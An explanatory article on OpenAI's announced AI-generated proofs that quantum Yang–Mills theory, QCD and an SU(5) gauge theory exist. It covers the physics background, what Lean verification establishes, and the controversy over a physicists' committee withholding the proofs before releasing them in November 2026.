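# The Yang–Mills and Standard Model Proofs That OpenAI Gave to a Group of Physicists

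## What is Yang–Mills theory, and what would it take to prove that it exists?

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside the atomic nucleus. On 26 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that its models had proved that the theory exists. It gave the proofs to five theorists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. In November Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained on his blog that the five were still keeping the proofs secret. He wrote that he had also heard that a small secret group of American theorists, formed after a workshop run by people tied to OpenAI, was getting preferred access to the leading AI models. The proofs have all been public since 25 November, when Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) released the last of them in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Woit responded with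 a post titled *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). The secret group he had heard about, which is separate from Gross's committee, has since named itself the Alignment Institute for Fundamental Science.

### Gauge symmetry and its groups

A field is a quantity with a value at every point of space and time, like the magnetic field around a magnet. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. A Chinese explainer, DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), illustrates this with clocks. If every clock in the world is put forward by an hour, Beijing is still an hour behind Japan. Similarly, a quantum field has a phase at each point, which is something like the hand of a clock, and turning all the phases by the same amount changes no prediction.

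Now suppose each place can set its clock however it likes. A particle that leaves Beijing on Beijing time may not match the local clocks when it arrives in Japan. The laws of physics can still hold only if there is a second field that specifies how the settings differ from each point to the next. Physicists call this second field a gauge field, and they call the freedom to set each clock separately a gauge symmetry. The gauge field has physical effects. In electromagnetism, for example, its waves are light.

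In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. The group of electromagnetism is U(1), whose operations are like the turns of a single dial. Two turns of a dial give the same result in either order. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a theory in which the order matters, as it does when one turns a book about two different axes. The relevant groups here are SU(2), SU(3) and SU(5), whose operations mix two, three and five components of a field, respectively. SU(N) has N² − 1 independent operations, and the theory built on it has one force field for each.

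| Group | Force fields | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| U(1) | 1 | Electromagnetism; also one part of the electroweak theory |
| SU(2) | 3 | The other part of the electroweak theory |
| SU(3) | 8 | The strong force, whose fields are the gluons |
| SU(5) | 24 | Proposed theories that unite all of the above |

The order of operations affects the equations. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* compares those of electromagnetism and Yang–Mills theory, where A is the gauge field and F is its strength, the quantity that corresponds to electric and magnetic fields. In electromagnetism F = dA, where dA measures how A varies from place to place. In Yang–Mills theory F = dA + A∧A. The extra term, a product of the field with itself, vanishes for U(1). For the other groups it makes the equations non-linear, so the field acts on itself. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*,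 compares this with light. Two beams pass through each other almost undisturbed because photons carry no electric charge. Gluons carry the charge that their own force acts on, so they pull on one another as well as on the quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons.

Yang and Mills knew that their theory had a flaw. Its waves travel at the speed of light, so its charged particles should have no mass, and nobody had seen such a particle. According to DoNews, Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar results earlier and decided not to publish them because of this problem. Yang said in 2019 that he and Mills went ahead because the theory was very beautiful and because field theory as a whole still had no precise mathematical description, so a later understanding might remove the difficulty.

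Physicists solved this problem differently for each nuclear force. For the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, they added the Higgs field. This field has a non-zero value even in empty space, which gives mass to the carriers of the weak force and leaves only the electromagnetic field with a long range. The strong force needed no such field. Its theory has a property called asymptotic freedom, which means that the force becomes weak at short distances, where the field behaves much as the classical equations predict. At long distances the force is strong and, according to Jaffe and Witten, the classical equations no longer describe the field well. Masslessness is a feature of the classical equations, so the quantum theory need not be massless.

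Three theories follow from this, each larger than the one before. Pure Yang–Mills theory contains only the force field. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the SU(3) version with quarks. The Standard Model combines SU(3), SU(2) and U(1), and includes all the known matter particles and the Higgs field. It describes every known force except gravity. It is harder to define than QCD because it is a chiral gauge theory, in which the weak force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles.

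SU(5) is the smallest SU(N) group that can contain all three groups of the Standard Model together. Experiments ruled out the SU(5) unified theories long ago, as Woit points out, but the group still has a mathematical advantage. The U(1) part of the Standard Model lacks asymptotic freedom, so its force grows stronger at short distances, where a rigorous construction needs to control it. Embedding U(1) in SU(5) avoids this problem.

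### How physicists compute with a theory that nobody has defined

These theories work well in practice, so it seems odd to ask whether they exist. The question arises because physicists take shortcuts and make assumptions to get a theory they can use, as 4 gravitons' physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains. Physicists seldom need a firmer foundation, because well-tested approximations and simulations answer their questions.

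The largest shortcut is the path integral. To predict a quantity in a quantum field theory, a physicist averages over every configuration the field could take, giving each a weight that depends on its action, a number computed from the field strength F. But a field has a separate value at each of infinitely many points, so the average runs over a space of infinitely many dimensions, which has no uniform measure of volume to average with. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formalization of QFT* that defining the path integral involves many choices that physicists often leave implicit, so the claims need to be checked again for each new application.

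Physicists can still get numbers by using perturbation theory. They start with a field that does not interact and add corrections in powers of the coupling g, the number that sets the strength of the force. The corrections include the effects of fluctuations at arbitrarily short distances, which add up to infinity. Renormalisation removes these infinities. Physicists leave out all fluctuations shorter than some cutoff distance, then adjust the theory's constants as the cutoff shrinks to zero so that the measurable answers converge to finite values.

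Renormalisation makes each term of the series finite, but in most known examples the series still diverges, so it has no sum. Jaffe and Witten note that the methods for extracting a sum from a divergent series work only in limited cases. Even so, the first few terms of a divergent series can give physicists an excellent approximation. In a toy series whose nth term has size n! × 0.1ⁿ, with alternating signs, the terms shrink until about the tenth, which is roughly 0.0004, and stopping there gives a very good approximation. After that the terms grow again, and the twenty-fifth is larger than 1.

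Such a series also cannot capture some quantities. For example, if one expands exp(−1/g²) in powers of g, every coefficient is zero. Physicists expect the masses in pure Yang–Mills theory to depend on g in roughly this way, so adding more corrections would not reveal them.

Kenneth Wilson proposed a different starting point, lattice gauge theory. He replaced continuous space and time with a grid of points and wrote down an action on the grid that keeps the gauge symmetry exactly. If the grid fills only a finite box, the average is an ordinary integral over finitely many variables, with no infinities. Physicists calculate the mass of the proton from QCD by estimating such integrals on a computer.

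A grid has preferred directions and a smallest distance, but the theory physicists want has neither. To construct that theory from the grid version, a mathematician has to prove that the predictions approach definite values as the grid spacing goes to zero, which is called the continuum limit, and also as the box grows to fill all of space. Physicists run simulations on several grids and extrapolate, which gives good evidence that these limits exist but doesn't prove it.

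Even if the limit exists, it may be a theory without interactions. The best-studied case is a simpler theory with one field φ and an interaction proportional to φ⁴. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that in two spacetime dimensions the cutoff theories converge to an interacting theory, even though some of their constants become infinite in the limit. They succeeded in three dimensions as well. In five or more, the interaction disappears in the limit. Four dimensions is the borderline, and when Jaffe and Witten wrote, all the evidence there also pointed to a theory without interactions. They connect this with the φ⁴ theory's lack of asymptotic freedom. Yang–Mills theory has asymptotic freedom, which made it the natural candidate for a four-dimensional theory that still has interactions in the limit.

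### What "existence" requires

Taking both limits would give a list of averages and correlations, but one would still have to show that these belong to a quantum theory. Physicists and mathematicians have written axioms for this purpose. Those of Lars Gårding and Arthur Wightman apply in real time. They require a space of quantum states on which the symmetries of special relativity act, and a single vacuum state that looks the same to every observer. No state may have negative energy. Measurements in two regions that no light signal can connect must not affect each other.

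Hardly anyone constructs a theory in real time, though, because the weights in the path integral oscillate there. Mathematicians instead replace time with an imaginary quantity. Time then behaves like a fourth direction of space and the weights become positive numbers, so the quantum field becomes a random field of the kind that statisticians study. A random field can't always be turned back into a quantum theory, because many random fields don't correspond to one.

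Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found conditions under which the return to real time is possible. The most important is reflection positivity, which applies to any quantity built from the field at positive times. The quantity's mirror image is formed by reversing the sign of time and taking the complex conjugate. When the quantity is multiplied by its mirror image, the average of the product must never be negative. In real time, this average becomes the squared length of a quantum state, and probabilities in quantum mechanics come from squared lengths, so a negative value would mean a negative probability.

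Suppose, for example, that the correlation between the values of a random quantity at two times, s apart, is exp(−s). The quantity at time t and its mirror image at −t are 2t apart, so the average of their product is exp(−2t), which is positive, as the condition requires. Now suppose that the correlation is exp(−s) cos(s). This is still a valid random process, but the correlation is negative when s is between about 1.6 and 4.7, so the condition fails and the process doesn't correspond to any quantum theory.

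Wilson's lattice theory satisfies reflection positivity at every grid spacing, and the property survives in the limit because averages that are never negative on any grid cannot have a negative limit. Jaffe and Witten call this a major advantage, since many other ways of handling the infinities destroy reflection positivity and there are few ways to restore it.

The axioms apply to quantum fields in general, so theories other than Yang–Mills can satisfy all of them, including the theory of a field with no interactions. Jaffe and Witten therefore add two conditions specific to Yang–Mills theory. The theory must have quantum fields that correspond to the gauge-invariant combinations of F, which are the combinations that do not depend on how the clocks are set. At short distances, the correlations of these fields must agree with the predictions of asymptotic freedom and perturbation theory,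 so physicists' successful calculations serve as a test of any candidate theory.

### The two parts of the Clay problem

On 24 May 2000, at the Collège de France in Paris, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes for seven unsolved problems. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles record in *The Millennium Prize Problems* that the US$7 million prize fund was divided equally among the problems, with no time limit. Jaffe and Witten wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to prove that, for any compact simple gauge group, a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on four-dimensional space-time and has a mass gap.

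"Compact simple" includes SU(2), SU(3) and SU(5), but excludes U(1) and therefore the combined group of the Standard Model. The problem also concerns only the force field, so it excludes QCD with quarks. Jaffe and Witten list theories with additional fields among the natural extensions. To "exist", a theory must satisfy axioms at least as strong as those of Wightman or of Osterwalder and Schrader. A footnote also rules out one kind of weak existence proof, and this exclusion matters a good deal for OpenAI's result.

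The vacuum has zero energy, and a theory has a mass gap if no state has an energy between zero and some positive number Δ. Electromagnetism has no mass gap, because a light wave can have arbitrarily little energy if its wavelength is long enough. The classical Yang–Mills equations also describe massless waves, so a gap has to come from the quantum behaviour of the field. Physicists have strong reasons to believe the gap exists. A force whose carriers have no mass acts across any distance, but the strong force fades outside the nucleus. Computer simulations are also consistent with a gap. A gap makes the correlation between distant measurements fall off exponentially with distance.

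People often confuse the mass gap with confinement, the fact that no experiment has ever pulled a single quark out of a proton. Antipov compares confinement to a stretched string. As a quark and an antiquark move apart, energy builds up in the field between them until there is enough to create a new pair, which leaves two composite particles and no free quark. Jaffe and Witten treat confinement as a separate property and do not ask for a proof of it.

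Both parts were open when the prize began, but existence was closer to a solution, with a substantial body of partial work. David Brydges, Jürg Fröhlich and Erhard Seiler had constructed a gauge theory in two dimensions, with the group U(1) of electromagnetism, which Jaffe and Witten called the only complete example of an interacting gauge theory that satisfies the axioms. In four dimensions nobody had a non-trivial example. The most promising work was by Tadeusz Balaban, who studied Yang–Mills theory on a lattice in a finite box, first in three dimensions and then in four, and proved estimates that hold however fine the lattice becomes. His results described the action at successive scales but did not cover the correlations of gauge-invariant quantities, which the axioms require. Jaffe and Witten still thought that existing methods could probably be extended to a full construction in a finite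 box, and that this alone would be a major breakthrough.

They were much less hopeful about the step to infinite volume and the mass gap, because no idea then available suggested how to proceed. If one could prove a gap that stays constant as the box grows, distant parts of the box would barely affect each other, and the infinite-volume limit would presumably become manageable. The gap was therefore expected to be proved first.

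A quarter of a century later, in March 2026, Douglas and colleagues still described both the definition of the theory and the mass gap as open questions. Part of the reason is that few people had tried to answer them. According to 4 gravitons, most physicists knew too little mathematics and most mathematicians too little physics, and those who might have succeeded thought the problem was too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on. OpenAI's announcement in October concerned the existence of the theory, and the mass gap remains unproved.

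### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

OpenAI's case for pure Yang–Mills theory includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Douglas and colleagues explain that the computer certifies that certain assumptions imply certain conclusions. People still have to judge whether the assumptions were right and whether the conclusions answer the question they had in mind.

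A mistake at that stage can be very small. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because a false statement has no proof. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a correct proof, which Lean will accept even though it doesn't establish the intended theorem.

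An expert can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. Statements in research mathematics are often harder to check, because they depend on definitions that Mathlib, Lean's standard library, does not yet contain. The Xena blog reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

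Mismatches between paper and code also occur in practice. In early October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have thought that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

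Two more routine checks are needed before anyone can rely on Lean's result. Somebody independent has to run the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 processor cores. Somebody also has to look for results that the code assumes without proof. Douglas and colleagues wrote a Lean proof that a field without interactions satisfies a version of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms in four dimensions. Their first release assumed three known theorems without proof, and later releases proved them or avoided needing them.

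That project also shows that turning physics into code involves choices. The same physical idea has several mathematical forms, and Douglas and colleagues sometimes chose one that suited the existing library better, even though a physicist would find it unusual. They were formalising a textbook construction whose result had an agreed definition, whereas Jaffe and Witten wrote that mathematicians lacked even a precise definition of quantum gauge theory in four dimensions. Whoever formalises the Yang–Mills theorem therefore has to decide how to state it, and others have to agree that the statement matches what physicists mean by the theory.

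The committee spent most of its early effort on this question. In its second statement, of 3 November, it said its task was to check that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By its fourth statement, it had concluded that for a problem like Yang–Mills, the validity of the formal proof is the easy part, since a computer can check it, and that the committee's hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The blog 4 gravitons similarly argues that even if the mathematics works, judging whether the result represents Yang–Mills theory takes knowledge of physics. Its author had doubted that AI would get to this problem soon because he expected persuading people that any particular construction counted to be harder than the mathematics.

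## What did OpenAI give to the physicists, and when was it made public?

### The announcement of 26 October

OpenAI announced the result without publishing the proof, so at first only the committee could compare the theorem with the announcement. The announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), appeared on Monday 26 October and covered two other results. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. In the other, from computer science, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size.

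OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it was trying a new way of turning such data into understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the results. According to DoNews, each group was to read and check the proof, write an explanation that people can follow, identify the earlier work the proof draws on, and decide how to release the material. The shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each of the three results. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof the same day but gave the physics proofs only to the physicists.

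This was a big change from three weeks earlier, when OpenAI had put 722 mathematics papers online at once. Woit found the collection so disorganised that he scrolled through a long list before noticing it was only a fraction of the whole. The week before that release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians and physicists, had published recommendations on how to release AI results. OpenAI said it had drawn on them, but Woit thought it had ignored them completely. In the October announcement, OpenAI wrote that its release process was still changing in response to feedback from academics.

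Woit copied the main physics claims into a blog post titled *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. OpenAI said it had a rigorous existence proof for "certain interacting quantum field theories containing gauge fields and fermions in four dimensions". Fermions are matter particles such as quarks and electrons. OpenAI named two of these theories, QCD and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". It then mentioned pure Yang–Mills theory as a "subproblem" and said that its existence is part of the Clay problem. The committee spent the next two weeks checking the Yang–Mills result, the smallest of the three that OpenAI had claimed.

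A completion here is a larger theory that contains a known one and still works at very short distances, where the known one may break down. DoNews described OpenAI's completion as a grand unified theory, which merges the forces of the Standard Model into one. Woit couldn't tell from the announcement which unified theory OpenAI meant, or what it meant by "existence". He also noticed that OpenAI had left out the mass gap. OpenAI said the work would begin a transition in which quantum field theory "becomes a mathematically rigorous field".

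According to OpenAI, its models produced a natural-language proof for Yang–Mills theory on 9 September and one for QCD on 18 September, and the company finished the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof on 16 October. OpenAI said it delayed the release until the Lean version was ready because the work was so long and complex. The passage that Woit quotes gives no date for a Lean version of the QCD proof and no date at all for the Standard Model proof.

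The dates also matter for deciding who was first. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, were using AI on the same problem and posting their progress publicly. Woit says they had posted a manuscript of about a thousand pages on Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions. They said they also had an existence proof in four dimensions, but it ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages. According to the blog 4 gravitons, OpenAI's timeline puts its result before Sussman and Alpöge posted their unfinished work.

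### The committee and its rules

According to 4 gravitons, OpenAI approached David Gross, who put together the rest of the group. The members later wrote that they had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's claim.

Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for discovering asymptotic freedom and is one of the founders of string theory, but he is not known for this kind of mathematical work. Arthur Jaffe is a major figure in the effort to put quantum field theories on a consistent mathematical footing, and he and Witten wrote the official description of the Clay problem. Michael Douglas has followed progress on the problem for twenty years and worked on the Lean formalisation of a field without interactions. The other two members, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, are mathematically skilled physicists, but the 4 gravitons blogger knew of no direct connection between them and this problem.

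The committee had expertise in the question it had to answer, mostly from Jaffe and Douglas. It was less independent than a journal's referees, who are chosen by an editor, because OpenAI produced the result and also chose the chair, who chose everyone else. 4 gravitons thinks OpenAI was pretty clearly looking for approval from someone theoretical physicists regard as a pillar of their community.

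There is little evidence of closer ties to OpenAI. Gross is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, which publishes the committee's statements. In the week before the announcement, KITP hosted a workshop on AI and physics whose six organisers all worked for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists. None of the six sat on the committee. Woit lists each organiser's position at OpenAI but mentions no such position for any of the committee's five members.

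However, Antipov reported on 12 November that the committee members had used OpenAI's Astra model to study the Lean code. They also admitted that they did not yet fully understand the proof.

On 3 November the committee published a list of rules and procedures. As Woit describes them, the members planned to keep the 1,147-page manuscript to themselves for the time being, work out how the proof goes, and eventually document what they had understood. They promised not to seek academic credit for "the discoveries produced by AI models", but expected recognition for "the understanding they develop" and for their write-ups and other materials.

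Woit objected to the second half of this rule because the committee members would get credit for understanding a document that nobody else was allowed to read, so nobody could compete with them. The members gave up very little under the first half, since people were unlikely to credit them with a proof that OpenAI had already announced as its own. Human physicists could still earn credit for explaining the proof and using it, and the rules gave the committee a head start on both.

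### Four statements and two releases

KITP had posted the committee's first statement by 28 October. The committee wrote that it had to hold the proof back because it might be wrong. It planned to check the definitions and the theorem in the Lean code, and then release the code. After that, it would bring in other experts to help it understand the proof more deeply and find uses for it in physics and mathematics.

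In its first statement, the committee also wrote that Balaban's ideas were among those that had enabled OpenAI to "follow the theory all the way to infinite distances", and that confinement and the mass gap remained open. Woit complained that the statement didn't explain what the completion of the Standard Model was. AGMAI had meanwhile called for OpenAI and the committee to release the details of the Yang–Mills proof immediately.

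The second statement came on 3 November, together with the rules. In it, Douglas and colleagues reported that the check of the Lean proof was going well and that they hoped to release the code the following week. They also promised a full day's notice before any release of AI-produced material. Two days later, Julien Lausson of the French technology site Numerama reported that the manuscript would have to wait. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) presented the promised release as a response to pressure from mathematicians.

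The committee kept to this schedule. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee announced the release on Monday 9 November and put the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, on Tuesday 10 November. The committee numbered its statement of 25 November as the fourth, so the third was probably either Monday's notice or a text that came with the code.

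Along with the code, the committee published a validation and an assessment. According to Antipov, the members had checked the statement of the theorem in the code, what the proof depends on, and whether the program runs. They concluded that OpenAI's model had constructed pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations, which they made public. From then on, anyone could study the argument for pure Yang–Mills theory without the manuscript, although it took more work.

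The QCD and Standard Model proofs were still unavailable. The next information came from OpenAI's science blog, which started on 15 November, according to the company's *Science* page. One of the first posts was by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist who was visiting OpenAI and had helped organise the KITP workshop. Craig wrote mainly about his own work on putting the Standard Model on a lattice. At the end he mentioned OpenAI's result, which he described as an existence proof for "the simplest unified Yang–Mills theory" with the Standard Model's force fields and matter particles.

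This is narrower than a claim to have completed the Standard Model, because it leaves out the Higgs field. Woit considered it more honest than the description in the October announcement, but readers still had no proof to check it against. Around the same time, a large group of prominent theorists published a statement criticising the withholding of results like this one.

The committee gave way on 25 November and released everything from OpenAI that it still held, exactly as it had received it. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of. In the fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues defended their decision to check the material first, but wrote that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set it. They wanted physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably organised by a professional society, and said that until then they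 would release material without delay.

The main item was the manuscript, which covers pure Yang–Mills theory, an SU(3) theory with quarks, and a chiral gauge theory based on SU(5). The release also included supplementary material on pure Yang–Mills theory. Woit's post about the release links to the committee's assessments of this supplement and of the QCD and SU(5) material, and he calls the last two highly incomplete.

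It is unclear exactly when OpenAI handed over the proofs. Woit mentioned the length of the manuscript when he wrote about the first statement, so the committee probably had the manuscript by the end of October.

| Item | OpenAI had it | The committee had it | The public had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills proof in natural language | 9 September | Probably late October | 25 November |
| QCD proof in natural language | 18 September | Probably late October | 25 November |
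| SU(5) theory, announced as a completion of the Standard Model | By 26 October | Probably late October | 25 November |
| Lean version of the pure Yang–Mills proof | 16 October | By 3 November | 10 November |
| Supplementary pure Yang–Mills material | Unknown | By 25 November | 25 November |

OpenAI had the Yang–Mills proof for 47 days before it told anyone outside the company about it, except the experts it approached. The committee then held the manuscript for about 30 more days. Woit and others directed most of their criticism at this second period, when people knew about the proof but couldn't read it. More than half of the delay came in the first period, while OpenAI was producing the Lean version and preparing the announcement. For the Lean code, the two periods were 10 days and 15 days.

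The committee also promised to release any further material from OpenAI when it arrives. It has offered to look at other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions, though it can't promise to review them all. People who submit work keep control of it and can publish it whenever they like. The committee also plans to recruit more experts and to hold meetings, first for this extended group and later for the wider community. The fourth statement seems to be the latest, since Woit, who followed the committee closely, had mentioned no fifth on his blog by early December.

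### How accurate was Woit's account?

Woit's blog was the most detailed running account of these events, and it was hostile. He knows the subject well, having worked on lattice gauge theory as a graduate student and spent much of his career on chiral gauge theories. He is best known for *Not Even Wrong*, a book criticising string theory, and he files many of his blog posts under the heading "This Week's Hype". His dispute with string theory, which Gross helped to found, began well before OpenAI was involved. Woit calls the manuscript "slop" and the announcement a "publicity stunt", but he also quotes the documents at length, so readers can separate what happened from his opinion of it.

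Some of his early guesses were wrong. He suspected in October that OpenAI had proved existence only in a small volume, but the committee's first statement contradicted this. He also expected the committee to keep the manuscript until it had finished studying it, but the committee released it after a month, with much of its work still to do. But soon after the announcement, he guessed that the "completion" of the Standard Model was an SU(5) theory with no Higgs field. The manuscript does describe an SU(5) theory, and Woit reports that it has no Higgs field.

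His accusation that the committee had not acknowledged the existence of the QCD and Standard Model proofs went too far. He made it in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, which he wrote the day after the Lean release, but KITP had acknowledged the proofs two weeks earlier. In the description attached to its *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, KITP wrote that Gross was chairing a collaboration to interpret a result on "quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model", and called Yang–Mills theory a subproblem.

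This was easy for Woit to miss, because a page description of this kind appears mainly in search results and link previews, and the institute wrote it, not the committee. The second statement is only about pure Yang–Mills theory, and the titles of the committee's second and fourth statements mention only Yang–Mills theory. Woit was also right that the committee had by then announced no plan to release the other two proofs.

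Woit's best-known complaint comes from a later post, *Getting Access*. He begins it by saying that the theorists were still keeping the proofs about Yang–Mills theory, QCD and the completion of the Standard Model secret "for their own use". In the rest of the post, he repeats things he had heard about a different group of physicists. He published it between 11 and 25 November, probably after the 15th, because he added the news of OpenAI's science blog to his previous post on the subject, not to this one.

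By then the complaint was partly out of date. The committee was still withholding the manuscript, and with it everything on QCD and the Standard Model. But the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory had been public since 10 November, as Woit had reported in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. Someone who read only *Getting Access* would have thought all the Yang–Mills material was still secret.

"For their own use" is Woit's interpretation of the committee's motives. The committee said it was checking whether the proofs were correct and whether they gave fair credit to earlier work. Its conduct is compatible with either motive, or both. The rules provide some support for Woit, since the members intended to study the manuscript before anyone else could and to receive recognition for what they learned from it. But they had also planned from the start to bring in outside experts and publish what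 they found, and they gave up the manuscript before they had finished with it.

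## Was there good reason to withhold the proofs?

The committee had a good reason to check OpenAI's work before vouching for it. Keeping everyone else from reading it meanwhile is harder to justify, and that is what most critics objected to. Douglas and colleagues acknowledged on 25 November that there were good arguments on both sides, and called their decision a judgement call.

### The committee's case

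The committee's first concern was that the claim might be wrong. OpenAI had brought the five members an important result, and they felt responsible for checking it before passing it on to other scientists. There was a real chance that the QCD and SU(5) proofs contained errors, since OpenAI's timeline mentioned a finished Lean version only for pure Yang–Mills theory.

For pure Yang–Mills theory, the committee worried more about whether the formal theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. That worry turned out to be reasonable. Douglas and colleagues report that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that its construction was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

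They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Working on this problem did little for the careers of the few people who did it, so citations are much of the reward they can expect. If a manuscript circulates without those citations, later authors may cite the manuscript and forget the people whose ideas it uses.

The committee's last argument was that it should follow a policy it could apply to anyone. This is a good principle, but it doesn't favour withholding, because releasing everybody's work immediately, with a warning that nobody has checked it, would also treat all submitters equally. And the hold applies only when a submitter leaves the decision about publication to the committee, as OpenAI did.

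The committee concluded from its experience with the first submission that it should hold such material for "a short, fixed period" and then release it with an account of what it does and does not establish. It compared this with arXiv, the website where physicists post papers before peer review, which holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. The committee said its own questions were harder and needed more time.

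The comparison with arXiv is weak. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission is a scholarly paper in the right subject area. They don't check proofs, and physicists are used to reading unrefereed papers there. The moderators also don't study the papers they are holding in order to write about them. The policy the committee defended on 25 November was milder than the one it had been following. It kept the Lean code for about two weeks, which could be called a short hold, but it kept the manuscript for about a month and had originally set no date for releasing it.

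### AGMAI and the theorists

AGMAI, the main group calling for immediate release, also began with an approach from OpenAI. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI asked some of the group's current members about setting up an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to create an independent group instead. The nine unpaid members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that apart from confidentiality requirements, nothing they have signed limits what they can say in public. He also concedes that nine people can't represent all mathematicians and that AI companies are free to ignore their advice.

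Jaffe and Witten wrote the official Clay description together, but Witten now belonged to the group asking for the proof's release and Jaffe to the group withholding it.

AGMAI had already considered a similar case. After OpenAI announced that many results existed but gave no details, AGMAI asked mathematicians in September how AI companies should release results. It received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) reports that a clear plurality supported its recommendations. The first principle is that a company with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. Another is that companies should pay for the work of understanding their results but not direct it.

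AGMAI called for the release of the Yang–Mills proof almost as soon as OpenAI announced it. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was already quoting the statement early on 27 October. AGMAI expressed great respect for the committee's members but said that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was delaying the release because the Lean version was unfinished. Since the company now said that version was finished, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

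This is a good answer to OpenAI, but it doesn't fully answer the committee. A finished Lean proof can still prove the wrong theorem, and the committee found a weakness of this kind. The argument also has little bearing on QCD or the SU(5) theory, where the finished Lean proof did not settle the matter. AGMAI's case for equal access is stronger because it applies whether or not a Lean version exists.

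In its September recommendations, AGMAI also asks the company to search the literature before release and to cite whoever first had an idea, even if its model found the idea independently. By this standard, OpenAI should have fixed the credits before it sent the manuscript to anyone. If formalising a proof would take unacceptably long, AGMAI recommends that the company release the proof anyway and state clearly how much of it a computer has checked. OpenAI could have done this in September, although AGMAI doesn't define an unacceptable delay.

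In mid-November, as Woit reported, a large group of prominent theorists released a statement criticising the practice of not making results like this one public. The committee could reply that AGMAI had asked mathematicians, and that physicists might want different rules, but criticism from its own field was harder to set aside. In its next statement, on 25 November, the committee began by acknowledging the controversy and announced the release of everything it still held.

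### Claims without proofs

Woit's main complaint, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, is that keeping the material secret for a month between the announcement and the release left no way to challenge OpenAI's misleading claims. He thinks this suited a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

This objection addresses the committee's main reason for withholding the proofs, which was to publish them together with an account of what they establish. But OpenAI had already published its own account on 26 October, and newspapers and websites had repeated it, so withholding the proofs did not delay the claims. Scientific journals often avoid this problem with an embargo, under which the paper and the press release come out on the same day. OpenAI chose the date of its announcement, so it bears most of the responsibility for the gap between the claims and the proofs.

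Woit exaggerates when he says there was no way to challenge the claims, because some corrections didn't require the proofs. On 28 October, for example, the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported in *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* that OpenAI had not solved the mass gap problem. Woit's early guess about the SU(5) theory was also right, but he could offer it only as a guess, and OpenAI's description remained the only authoritative one.

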